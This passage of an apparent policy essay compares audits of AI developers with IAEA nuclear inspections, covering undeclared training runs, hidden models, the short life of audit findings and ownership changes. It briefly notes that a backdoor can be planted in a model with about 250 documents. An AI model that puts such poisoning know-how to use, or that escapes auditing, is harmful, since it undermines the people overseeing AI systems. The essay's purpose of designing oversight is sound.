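| **Illinois SB 315** | Signed; audits begin in 2028 | Only if the developer's obligations cover them |
| **EU AI Act** | Enforcement powers from August 2026 | The Commission could look, but the Act sets no routine search |
| **California SB 53** | In force since January 2026 | No search, but it protects some employees who report one |

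A law can require audits before enough auditors have been trained to do them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a regulatory framework proposed by OpenAI and found that most of what the framework needed to work, including the bodies that would assess developers, did not yet exist.

### Nuclear inspectors and purposes unknown

Nuclear inspectors have long monitored activities whose purpose they can't observe. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the standard agreement, inspectors try to detect in time whether a country has diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". For plutonium, a significant quantity is 8 kilograms. Inspectors measure the material, compare their measurements with the country's records, and use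 seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved it between visits.

Because of the words "purposes unknown", the inspectors don't have to prove what a government wants. If 8 kilograms are missing and the government can't explain where they went, the inspectors can report that. The agency's board then decides whether the country has broken its agreement and can refer the case to the UN Security Council. Governments draw their own conclusions about intent, often with help from their intelligence services.

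AI auditors could divide the work in the same way. They would report an undeclared training run, a gap in the logs or an unexplained change to the weights. A regulator, court or customer would decide what the finding implied about the people responsible.

The comparison with nuclear inspections fails because the quantities differ. Making a nuclear bomb takes kilograms of a rare material, so inspectors can ignore a missing gram. A backdoor may take only 250 documents, so auditors cannot safely ignore any amount of data or computing, however small. Auditors could still use this kind of accounting to find large secret training runs, which is how Brundage and colleagues mainly use it.

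Nuclear inspection also shows the danger of checking only what a country declares. The IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared sites in the 1980s. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at places it had never declared. The agency then developed the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples. A developer's undeclared models pose the same problem, and the surprise inspections in the fourth level of Brundage and colleagues' scheme are a similar remedy.

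### How long an audit's findings last

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose listing with each finding the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and having the finding expire automatically when any of them changes. Auditors would review a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, examine major releases as they happen, and monitor the running system continuously.

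A computer can check some of a system's settings, but a developer's intentions can change without leaving any trace in the system. Auditors who interviewed every executive in March could correctly conclude that none planned to misuse the model, and an executive could form such a plan in April. A competitor might buy the company, or the board might replace its chief executive. A government could also order the company to change the model, even if its managers had been sincere with the auditors.

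Formal commitments only partly solve this, because the people who inherit them can withdraw. North Korea had accepted IAEA inspections, but expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced the next month that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's earlier measurements were still correct, but no one could tell from them what the country was doing after the inspectors left. A company that has volunteered for audits can end them much more easily.

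The ministry can prepare for some of these changes. Its contract could require notice of any sale or change of control, followed by a new audit, and give the ministry the right to refuse updates until the audit is finished. The ministry could also keep a copy of the audited weights and run them on its own machines. A new owner could not alter that copy, but anything the auditors had missed would still be in it.
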